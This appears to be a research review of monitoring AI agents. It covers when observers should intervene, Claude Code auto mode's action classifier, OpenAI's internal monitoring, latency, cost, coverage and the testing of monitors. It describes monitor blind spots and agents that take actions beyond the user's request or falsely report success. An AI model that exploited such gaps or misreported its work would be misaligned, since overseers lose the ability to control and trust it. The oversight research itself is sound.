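Some errors need no intervention because the agent notices and corrects them. *When to Intervene?* measured how often this happens in 1,259 recorded runs on websites and desktop programs. In one run, an agent looking up flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

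Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% on the desktop benchmark and 32.8% on the web benchmark. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, but the slowest took 78 steps on the desktop tasks and 48 on the web tasks.

For desktop tasks, waiting two steps before intervening looks reasonable when the error is harmless. Agents eventually fixed 54.8% of their errors, at least half of them within two steps. They fixed at most 38% of the errors that remained after that. The best waiting time will differ between agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its desktop errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

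Waiting makes sense for a wrong click but not for a wrong payment, which does harm immediately. An observer should also stay ready to intervene when an agent has fixed only some of its errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they fixed some and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none.

The researchers also trained a system to predict, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it. Depending on the agent's model, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent never fixed, and about 70% of its warnings were right. Nobody intervened in these runs, so the study doesn't show that acting on the predictions would have helped. The agent might have failed to fix the flagged errors even with help.

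### How much to tell the agent

Agents are less likely to correct a mistake when nothing alerts them to it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. The agent started each request in a new conversation but kept the code it had already written, and hidden tests checked the result. On average, the ten agents finished 51% of the chains with working code.

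The researchers then added a single message after each failure, which told the agent that outside verification had failed and that it should fix the code, without saying what was wrong. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without the message, and average chain completion rose to 59%.

In a separate test, five models received the message in the same conversation in which they had made the mistake. They repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes. After a repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% when the mistake remained. Waiting a long time for an agent to correct itself can therefore lead to more failures when later work builds on the mistake.

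When agents had to make the repairs in a new conversation, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the agent having to rediscover its own work before it could fix it.

Feedback that named the failing tests worked much better than a vague message. In the same conversation, it raised GPT-5.6's repair rate from 30% to 46% and Kimi K3's from 29% to 47%. It took about three rounds of the vague message to achieve as much. In a new conversation, naming the tests raised Claude Opus 5.5's repair rate from 17% to 45%. But the agent also changed more code, so the share of its repair attempts that broke a previously passing test rose from 7% to 12%.

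The observer should report the discrepancy to the refund agent, such as "the payment service declined refund R-58, and no money moved", instead of just reporting that verification failed. After the agent responds, the observer should recheck both the refund and the rest of the order.

False alarms did little harm in these tests. When Cuadron and Gupta told two agents that correct work had failed, the agents broke it less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.6 broke 1.4% of its correct submissions after a false alarm and fixed 28.7% of its failed ones after a real alarm. With those rates, d/(r+d) gives a break-even failure rate of about 5%, compared with 53% in the question-answering example.

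Timing probably explains much of the difference. These alarms came after the agent had finished, when it could run the code and see that it worked, whereas the critic's warnings interrupted an agent mid-task. Whether the alarm arrives in the same conversation also matters. When it arrived in a new one, false alarms broke sound work in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases.

Even rare damage adds up over a long job. GPT-5.6 completed 47% of its chains when half of all correct submissions were rejected, compared with 60% with perfect verification and 44% with no verification.

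Every real alarm was based on the hidden tests, which were reliable, and most observers have no evidence that good. A read-back from a payment service is nearly as reliable, but only for the one fact it covers.

### Diagnosing a failure before the next attempt

The strongest evidence for intervention comes from a system that first works out why a run failed. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's agent that had to deposit a $25 cheque and then close the account. The agent left the amount out of the deposit call, so the deposit failed and the account couldn't close. When it diagnosed its own failure, it blamed the account information and repeated the faulty call.

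AgentTether divides a failed run into decisions and builds a graph linking those that share data or an error. It flags unusual parts of the graph, and a separate model traces the failure back to a likely cause. The agent receives the resulting guidance at the start of its next attempt, and a memory records which problems are already fixed. Tracing backwards matters because, in the failed banking runs with a wrong or missing action, the first such error came a median of four required steps before the end.

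The researchers' agent failed 123 of 261 simulated customer-service tasks. They then allowed it up to three more attempts at each failed task.

| Help before and during each new attempt | Failed tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| The benchmark's verdict on the last attempt | 39.0% |
| The agent's own reflections | 44.7% |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 60.2% |
| The diagnosis and corrections during the run | 69.1% |

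Retrying alone fixed many of the tasks, and the full system added about 26 points beyond that. A verdict that didn't give a cause helped no more than no verdict at all, much like the critic's vague warnings.

Agents needed corrections during the run because they drifted away from good guidance. Without corrections, half of the new attempts had violated the guidance by the 13th tool call. In banking, adding corrections fixed 13 tasks that the diagnosis alone had not, but lost 3 that the diagnosis had fixed. The agent received an average of 29 corrections in the 3 lost tasks and 11 in the 13 fixed ones. Repeated warnings around a necessary action could make the agent change its plan instead of taking the action.

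These results are consistent with the disruption–recovery condition, because Zhao and colleagues worked only with tasks that the benchmark had already marked as failed. They therefore measured r, with no successful runs for an intervention to disrupt. An operator without such a benchmark could approximate this by confirming a failure with a read-back before starting a repair. The next attempt must also account for any payments and emails that the first one sent, because a real shop can't reset its database between attempts.

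## Choosing when the observer runs, and what it costs

An observer can check an action before it happens, while the agent keeps working, or after the run has ended. In the invented refund run, the timeout arrives at 10:00:36, the agent tries to send the confirmation email at 10:00:39, and it writes its closing message at 10:00:43. An observer that checks before each action can hold the email until the check finishes. An observer that works alongside the agent can start at 10:00:36, but the email goes out three seconds later whether or not the check has finished. An observer that runs after the closing message can only arrange a correction.

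| Timing | What the observer can do | Delay to the agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Prevent the action | Every checked action waits | A false alarm blocks sound work |
| Alongside the agent | Warn or stop the agent at a later step | Little or none | The harm may come first |
| After the run | Report the problem or repair it | None | Some effects are permanent by then |

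### Before each action: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user before doing either. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped paying attention to them. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic launched auto mode, in which a language model decides instead (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

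Many actions never reach that model. Tools that only read go ahead at once, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests, new subagents and changes outside the project folder have to wait for a check in two stages:

1. The model reads the transcript and gives a one-word answer, block or allow. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs.
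2. If it blocks the action, it reads the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer decides.

Because the two prompts differ only in their last instruction, the second reading can reuse nearly all the stored computation from the first. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system rarely has to do the reasoning.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic wanted it to judge the agent's actions without the agent's justifications for them. When the developers added the agent's messages and the tool results, the model got worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

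This view is enough to decide whether the user authorised an action, but not to check whether a report is true. If the agent claims that all the tests passed, the model has no test results to compare with the claim, so catching false reports of success requires another check.

Anthropic published these error rates at launch:

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
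| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Sound action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's request | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

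When the observer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually causes only one retry, which matters a lot in a session with hundreds of actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared auto mode with human approval. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

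That is strong evidence that routine approval by people catches very little. It doesn't show how auto mode compares with a careful reviewer, and the testers might have been more cautious if they had been working on their own projects. Auto mode caught 83% of the real cases at launch, but the 89% doesn't mean it had improved since then, because commands chosen to be clearly dangerous are probably easier to recognise.

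Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

Some of the later changes give the model a small world state. It now receives information about whether a code repository is public or private and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, what that work is. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the system with synthetic attacks before and after changes that mainly added this kind of context. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

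Auto mode became the default for individual and Team plans on 14 August, and Anthropic stopped charging those users for the tokens the check uses. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. According to its *permission modes* documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and VS Code on any plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

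Checking a tool call before it runs makes the agent wait for an answer, and a refusal also makes it replan. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects on a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. The checking software first applies each tool call to a copy of the world state and tests the result against rules. It carries out the call only if the rules allow it.

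The check took an average of 5.2 microseconds. Refusals added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning, which takes seconds with a language model. Over 400 missions, a scripted planner that didn't know the rules broke them in 77% of missions without the check and in none with it. With the check, it delivered the patient's record in 85% of missions instead of all of them, because the other 60 had no permitted way to deliver it. An operator presumably prefers those failures to broken rules.

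### Alongside the agent: the Cognitive Companion

For *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) built two versions of an observer that looks for signs that a model is repeating itself, drifting off the task or stuck. If the observer finds any, it adds a short piece of guidance to the agent's context.

In one version, the language model that does the task also classifies the agent's last three steps after every second step. These checks took about 11% of the total running time, adding about 12% to the agent's own time, so this version is only partly parallel.

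The other version is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway while it writes, so the probe needs no extra model calls, and Khan and Khan measured no delay. But a probe requires access to the activations, which most commercial services don't give their customers.

They tested both on six reasoning tasks with Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. The table shows the change in quality relative to the model alone, in standard deviations.

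| Task | Language-model version | Probe version |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.47 |

The probe's average depends heavily on the liar paradox task and falls to about 0.16 without it. Each figure comes from three runs per condition, and the model scored its own work. In several experiments, the scores matched or beat those of the model alone even though the companion never intervened, so chance or biased scoring can apparently produce differences of this kind.

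Khan and Khan suggest that companions help with open-ended tasks and tasks prone to loops, but have no effect or do harm on tasks with a clear end product. Their figures don't support this very well. The language-model version's largest gain was on algorithm design, which has a clear end product, and both versions did badly on the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle with no agreed answer. They call the work a feasibility study, which is fair. The probe's best training set had only 35 examples, all labelled by the language-model version, so the probe was trained to reproduce the judgments of a companion that hardly helped on average.

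The study shows that an observer can run beside an agent with little or no added delay. But its tasks had no outside effects, so a late warning wasted only some text.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) proposes scoring an agent's observer on when it raises its first flag. The flag counts only if it comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and before it has carried out the overall goal. That window had a median length of ten messages in one half of the benchmark and two in the other. An observer that runs only every few steps would often miss a two-message window.

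Timing the flag was much harder than detecting a harmful run. On the runs with the longer window, most of the monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful runs and at most 10% of the harmless ones. But they placed the first flag inside the window in only 14% to 50% of the harmful runs. Almost all the mistimed flags came before the agent had done anything wrong.

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) supports the same conclusion with much weaker evidence, from one run and one main annotator. Three models judged each of the run's 56 actions. They could roughly locate the problem but not the right moment to intervene, and the smallest model never recommended intervening. This is only a hint, but it should worry anyone who plans to pay for a model call at every step.

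### After the run: OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. A strong language model reads the sessions, and the more serious cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. The system covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the rest comes mainly from custom or local setups. According to IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, a shorter delay could eventually allow the system to check actions before they happen instead of afterward.

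Half an hour is soon enough to cancel a leaked password or tell a customer that a refund failed, but too late to recall an email. The remaining 0.1% isn't a random sample, and agents in unusual setups may well fail in unusual ways.

Waiting until the agent has finished saves the agent's time and also lets the observer use evidence that arrives late. In the refund run, the payment service's refusal reached the log at 10:01:11, almost half a minute after the agent had finished. The observer can also read the whole transcript once instead of following it step by step, and a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time without disturbing the agent.

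### The cost in tokens

An observer that uses a language model pays for the text the model reads and the text it writes. Pramod and colleagues give a formula for one run, which in simplified notation is

Cost = a × Σ vₜ + b × n × Σ wₜ

Here vₜ is the number of tokens the model reads at check t, wₜ is the number it writes in one answer, and n is the number of answers it averages at each check. The price per token is a for reading and b for writing.

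The choice of what to read usually matters most. Take a run of 60 steps with 1,000 tokens each, where the observer checks every step:

| What the observer reads at each step | Calculation | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| The new step | 60 × 1,000 | 60,000 |
| The new step and an 800-token world state | 60 × 1,800 | 108,000 |
| The whole history so far | 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) | 1,830,000 |

Rereading the history takes about 17 times as many tokens as using the world state. The gap widens on longer runs because the number of tokens needed for rereading grows with the square of the number of steps. At 120 steps, rereading the history takes 7.26 million tokens, while using the world state takes 216,000.

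Caching narrows the gap, because each new reading begins with text the model has already processed. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Of the 1.83 million tokens, 60,000 are new and 1.77 million are repeats, so the total cost is the same as for 237,000 new tokens. This is still more than twice the cost of the world state.

Skipping harmless steps saves more tokens. If only six of the 60 steps are risky and they come at regular intervals, reading the full history before each one takes 210,000 tokens in total. Reading each risky step with the world state instead takes 10,800.

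The saving is real only if the table contains what the judge needs. A judge that sees the refund amount and the payment service's decision can check a confirmation email against them, but it can't detect that the customer asked for an exchange unless the table includes that request.

Output tokens can also account for most of the observer's cost. A one-word verdict at each of 60 steps costs almost nothing. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, the total is 30,000 tokens. Averaging five such answers per step raises it to 150,000, more than the model reads when it uses the world state. Auto mode avoids most of this output by reasoning only about actions that its first stage has blocked.

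After a run, reading less saves fewer tokens. In *MCAIR* (2026), a study of probes for agents that misreport their work, a judge using GPT-4o-mini used an average of 1,160 tokens to assess a run from its final answer alone and 4,960 with the full trajectory. With the final answer alone, the judge has only the agent's claim to assess, so the extra 3,800 tokens are usually worth using.

### From microseconds to seconds

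Rules, small classifiers and language models differ in speed by a factor of a hundred thousand or more. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that makes no model calls. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The monitor took 7 microseconds on a typical run, while the agent's model took 3.6 seconds.

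A monitor can be fast without being useful, though. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld 33.5% of the answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But withholding a third of the answers at random would have lowered that share to about 37%. The rules therefore did about four percentage points better than chance, and they left many tasks unanswered.

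*NEXUS* (2026) describes a small classifier that decides on a proposed tool call in about 0.2 milliseconds on one processor core. On 200 test cases, it reached an F1 score of 0.881 at spotting unsafe calls, compared with 0.956 for GPT-4o, which took about 1.2 seconds. Both did much worse at choosing the right response, with an accuracy of 0.435 for the classifier and 0.555 for GPT-4o.

A poor implementation can cancel the speed advantage of a small classifier. In *Parallax*, the classifier took 1.9 seconds, nearly as long as the language model behind it, because of the time needed to start the software around it. Classifiers of that type typically need 10 to 50 milliseconds.

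*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed several designs on the same robot tasks. AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier, took almost no time. Designs that called a fine-tuned model once per check added less than a second per task, and designs that needed several model calls added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. The table also includes *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that combines all three kinds of check.

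| Kind of check | System | Measured time | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules over a world state | Kekatos and colleagues | 5.2 µs (mean) | Event |
| Rules over a transcript | *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* | 7.0 µs (median) | Run |
| Probe | *MCAIR* | 0.12–0.18 ms | Score |
| Small monitor | *NEXUS* | 0.205 ms (median) | Decision |
| Rules and a small classifier | *Agent-Sentry* | Under 10 ms | Run |
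| One call to a fine-tuned model per check | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* | 0.12–0.60 s | Task |
| Model judge | *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s (mean) | Call |
| Model judge | *MCAIR* | About 1–3 s | Call |
| Model judge | *Parallax* | 2.1 s (median); 5% above 3.4 s | Call |
| Several model calls | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* | 7.6–22.8 s | Task |

The measurements use different units and hardware, so only the large gaps between them are meaningful. Those gaps are consistent with the earlier figures of about a millisecond for text classifiers and four seconds for judges of false success.

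How much a delay matters depends on how fast the agent works. With the reply times of 1 to 30 seconds given earlier, a judge that takes two seconds could triple the length of a quick step or add 7% to a slow one. Rules run too fast to add a noticeable delay. In the refund run, the email left three seconds after the timeout. A judge that started at the timeout and took two seconds would finish one second before the email left, but one that took four seconds would be too late unless the gateway held the email.

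### What the observer can see

An observer can read every action and still miss whole types of failure, so its coverage of actions and its coverage of failure types need to be measured separately.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) tested eight rules on runs with six types of planted fault. Although the rules examined every step, they caught every fault of four types and none of the other two.

Adding a rule can fill such a gap, but it can also cause false alarms. One added rule, which required certain tools in a certain order, caught all 50 faults of a type the original rules didn't cover and raised no false alarms on the clean test runs. It also flagged 27 of 47 runs by actual agents that the original rules had passed. Many of those flags were probably false, because agents can often do a job in more than one order.

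OpenAI's 99.9% figure is the share of traffic monitored, and it doesn't measure how many kinds of failure the monitor would recognise. Auto mode deliberately skips many actions, which lowers its coverage but not necessarily its value, since those actions are easy to review or reverse. Some incidents leave no trace in the text that an observer reads.

An operator can measure coverage of actions by comparing the effects recorded in other systems with the gateway's log. If the payment service lists 1,000 refunds and the log contains 990 of them, the observer sees 99% of refunds. The operator should measure coverage separately for each type of action, because a high average can hide a tool that nobody connected to the gateway.

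Kekatos and colleagues found that problem in their own system. Three of its tools could place a patient's record somewhere without being checked against the rule about where records may go. They added an automatic test that tries a forbidden placement with every tool that can place records and checks that it is refused each time. They conclude that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools, not the set of rules. Any operator who adds a tool should rerun such a test.

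The operator needs a list of the kinds of failure, which can come from past incidents, customers' complaints and the audit of finished runs that showed an observer was needed. The operator then marks whether any trigger or claim check could detect each kind, even in principle. For example, an observer that reads only payment records could detect a refund of the wrong amount but not a rude email.

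Suppose an observer sees 90% of the relevant actions, has checks for the kinds of failure that make up 70% of all failures, and catches 80% of the failures it can see. If the three figures are independent, it catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about half, of all failures. A published recall of 80% normally refers only to the third figure.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose 2% of an operator's 1,000 runs end in false success, and the observer has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 16 of the 20 false successes and 49 of the other 980 runs, so about three out of four alarms are false, even though both rates sound good.

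In general, if p is the share of bad runs, q the recall and f the false-positive rate,

precision = p·q / (p·q + (1 − p)·f)

| False success | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 16 | about 10 | 62% |
| 20% | 5% | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Benchmarks usually resemble the last row more than the first, because researchers fill them with failures. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 scores and set the threshold by the false-positive rate, as designers should for any trigger. Some of their monitors gave the top suspicion score to so many harmless runs that no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%. An operator can discover this problem before deployment by scoring only a few hundred sound runs.

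An observer with 25% precision may still be useful. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing 65 alarms takes about 11 hours and finds 16 failures, while reviewing 65 runs at random would find one or two. But if each alarm stops the agent, 49 customers have to wait even though their refunds were correct.

A quick confirmation step can remove most of the false alarms. For the refund agent, a read-back on each of the 65 flagged runs would do this. Confirmation by a second model is riskier because it may also discard real alarms, as the second stage of auto mode did.

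Checking every step makes the problem much worse, since each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and its errors are independent, about 95% of sound 60-step runs will have at least one false alarm. To keep that share at 5%, the false-alarm rate per step has to be below 0.09%. Even at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported at launch, about 21% of sound runs with 60 checked actions would have at least one false block. Checking before each action is practical at that rate only because the agent can retry after a false block instead of losing the whole run.

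### Assigning a check to each action

The first question for each condition is whether code can decide it. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days in microseconds. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment, and code that only looks for a mention of a conflict will approve disclosures that nobody has assessed. Using a language model to count the days wastes seconds and money and may introduce an error.

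A rule works only if each of its conditions goes to the right kind of check. If each condition has a 95% chance of being assigned correctly, a rule with five conditions has all of them assigned correctly only 77% of the time. The paper argues that language models can't make these assignments reliably themselves, so a person should at least review them for any rule that protects money or private data.

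The fast checks run first, and a model judges only the actions they can't decide. In *Agent-Sentry*, rules and a small classifier settled most decisions, and a model judge handled the remaining 3.1%. The average delay per run fell from 2.4 seconds, when the judge checked every action, to 0.073 seconds.

Reversibility decides the timing. Let L be the loss that an operator could have prevented by catching a mistake before the action instead of afterwards. Let c be the cost of the check, including the delay, and D the cost of wrongly blocking a sound action. With p, q and f now describing single actions, checking first is worthwhile when

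p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D

Suppose, with invented figures, that p = 0.02, q = 0.8, f = 0.05, c = $0.01 and D = $2 for the confirmation email. If a false confirmation costs the shop $20 in complaints and staff time (L = $20), the left side is $0.32 and the right side is about $0.11, so the observer should hold the email. For an internal note that a colleague can correct, L might be $0.50. The left side is then less than a cent, so the check can wait.

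For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | None beyond the log | – |
| Save a draft or a note | Yes | Rules for repetition and errors | Alongside |
| Issue a refund | Partly | Rules over the world state, with a judge if the policy needs interpretation | Before |
| Send a confirmation | No | Rule that the payment service has accepted the refund | Before |
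| Report to staff | Yes, until someone relies on it | Claim check and read-back | After the run, before delivery |

Each check also needs a time limit, because a judge may be slow or unavailable when the agent is about to act. If no verdict arrives in time, the observer can log the timeout and let the agent save a draft, but it should keep blocking a refund or a confirmation, as it should when a handover goes unanswered.

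## Testing the observer before trusting it

An observer that raises no alarms may be watching a reliable agent, or it may be broken. In the personal-assistant system that Wu runs, 67 automated checks reported success for months without testing anything. The program that ran them read the wrong field of a file for their code, got an empty string and ran that. Nobody noticed until a new check passed during a test in which the fault it was supposed to catch had been deliberately introduced.

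Wu's October 2026 study of the observer in the same system shows how to look for such faults in advance. Wu tested the observer on past incidents, then ran it in shadow mode, where its verdicts are recorded but not acted on, and only then let it raise alerts.

### Labelling past incidents

Testing starts with a list of past incidents. Each incident should have a label that records what evidence existed at the time and where it was, who noticed the failure and how long that took, and which of the observer's rules should fire.

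The list should include incidents that the observer could never have seen. Of Wu's 24 labelled incidents, 16 left no trace in the texts that the observer reads, 5 were partly visible to it, and 3 were fully visible. Even if the observer detected every incident it could at least partly see, it would detect at most a third of the total.

No independent annotator checked Wu's labels, but automated tests use the labels that name a rule and fail if that rule doesn't fire. These tests expose labels that don't match the code, but they can't show whether an incident marked "out of scope" really was. The list also contains only failures that somebody noticed, so an operator should add any found in a random audit of finished runs.

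### Replaying them

If an observer only reads, as Wu's does, a replay means giving it the saved text or log. An observer that blocks actions needs a replay in which the block can take effect.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a testing tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. A developer can then repeat the run with some steps taken from the recording and others carried out by new code. In one test incident, an agent requested a refund using an amount taken from the order number, and the fix was to add a cap inside the refund tool. The test replays the model's first reply from the recording, so the agent requests the same wrong amount every time. The test then runs the refund tool's current code and passes only if the tool rejects the request.

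A test that took every step from the recording couldn't show whether a repair worked, because it would return the old refund whatever the tool's code did. In all six of Chawla and Koul's incidents, such a test failed the repaired code as well as the faulty code.

They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests that ran the tools live detected 51 of these changes, and full replay detected none. No test built from those recordings could detect another 110, because each recording contains only one input. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through.

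Suppose the invented refund agent makes the same mistake and tries to refund $7,731 on order 7731. A replay can show that a cap stops this refund, but the replay would pass whether the cap was $245 or $7,000. The shop also needs test cases close to the limit, such as a refund of $245, which should go through, and one of $246, which shouldn't.

Each incident also needs a harmless counterpart, or an observer could get a perfect score by blocking everything. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses such pairs to test safeguards for agents that manage computer infrastructure. The status information changes the same way in both versions, but the action's preconditions still hold in the harmless one. Every safeguard judges the same saved proposal, so any difference in the results must come from the safeguards.

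For the refund agent, both versions could contain the timeout and the confirmation email, but the payment service has declined R-58 in one and accepted it in the other. A rule that blocks every email after a timeout would wrongly stop the email about the accepted refund, while a read-back would lead to the right decision in both versions.

Chawla and Koul's evidence comes from six small agents with simulated models. Their software can't yet reproduce an exception from a recorded step, so a refund tool that raises an exception on a timeout would need a hand-written substitute. Any tool that runs live in a test should use a test account.

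### Disabling each rule

Catching an incident doesn't show which rule did the work. To find out, Wu turned off the rule that each incident relied on and ran the replay again. The observer had five rules, which looked for:

- error codes or error messages in a text meant for the user
- confident wording, such as "research shows", attached to a weak source
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications
- claims that one thing "is essentially" another, with no label for the strength of the evidence
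- repeated filler, or headings with nothing under them

The observer flagged all six texts taken from past incidents when every rule was on, but missed each one when the relevant rule was off. Automated tests now repeat this procedure and reject any change that fails it.

If an alarm still fires after the tester disables its rule, another rule that covers the same incident may be triggering it. The tester should disable both rules before concluding that either is useless.

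The observer raised no false alarms on four sound texts, but it missed all four fabrications of kinds that no rule covered. One was a made-up conference acceptance, which contained no error message or familiar phrase. The perfect score on known patterns shows that the observer can catch repeats, which is unsurprising since Wu wrote the rules from those incidents. An earlier audit similarly found that the system's other checks would have fully caught none of 15 incidents in advance but would block a repeat of 13.

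### What a few cases can show

If an observer's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent sound cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four cases, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53. An observer that raises a false alarm on half of all sound texts would still pass Wu's test about one time in 16. The same calculation gives limits for the other results, including the live periods described below.

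| Wu's result | Limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 known patterns caught | At least 61% caught |
| 0 of 4 false alarms | At most 53% |
| 0 of 4 new patterns caught | At most 53% caught |
| 26 shadow days without an alert | Alerts on at most 11% of days |
| 12 enforcing days without an alert | Alerts on at most 22% of days |

These limits are valid only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the observer will meet. Wu's six known patterns were not a random sample, so even the 61% is optimistic for anything except close repeats of those patterns.

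An operator needs 59 sound cases with no false alarms to show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Sound runs are usually plentiful, so there is rarely a good reason to test on only four.

The textbook confidence interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, is badly misleading when an observer raises no false alarms, because it runs from 0% to 0% however few cases were tested. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The software package presented in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

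Model judges can label more cases cheaply, but more labels don't remove the judge's bias. Arawjo warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores. In simulations with many common measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. The recommended remedy is to have people label a random subset of cases, use those labels to estimate the judge's error, and correct the overall result.

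### Requiring evidence that anyone can find

When one of Wu's rules fires, a model judge reads the text. It considers, for example, whether the source material supports each factual statement and whether the text treats error messages as news. Judges sometimes invent defects, so the observer applies a verbatim-evidence rule:

1. The judge gives a verdict and quotes the passages that support it.
2. Ordinary code searches the text for each quotation, word for word.
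3. The code discards any quotation that it can't find.
4. If the judge has accused the text of a failure and no quotation remains, the code changes the verdict to "clean".

An operator can therefore check any failure the judge reports by searching the text for the quotation. But requiring a quotation makes the observer miss some real failures. The judge might detect a defect but paraphrase the evidence, or detect that something is missing, which leaves nothing to quote.

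A judge can also make a false accusation based on a real quotation. When Wu's judge reported the "truncation" described earlier, it had been given a sample that ended in the middle of a word. The verbatim rule alone might not have prevented this, because the half-word at the cut also appears in the full document, so the judge must also be told when it is reading a sample.

There is little evidence about how well Wu's judge works. The offline tests did not include it, and no rule fired during the planned live periods. Wu hopes that the judge can recognise new kinds of fabrication, but by default it reads a text only after a rule has fired, so fabrications that all the rules miss would never reach it. Sending it a small random sample of unflagged texts would partly fix this.

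### Failures that no rule anticipated

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) ran a much larger test of unfamiliar failures in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They had AI agents write programs that perform a task without calling a model at every step. The agents improved the programs over repeated trials, and some were told to include checks on whatever the program relied on. The researchers then changed the environment in ways the agents had not seen, and counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance.

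The agents' own checks were compared with two outside detectors. A general monitor learned the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raised an alarm when a run left those ranges. An outcome rule raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half the usual average. The table covers programs written by OpenAI's Codex. Each cell gives the share of failures missed, then the share of unchanged runs with a false alarm.

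| Task | Failures | Own checks | General monitor | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52%, 21% | 5%, 3% | 7%, 5% |
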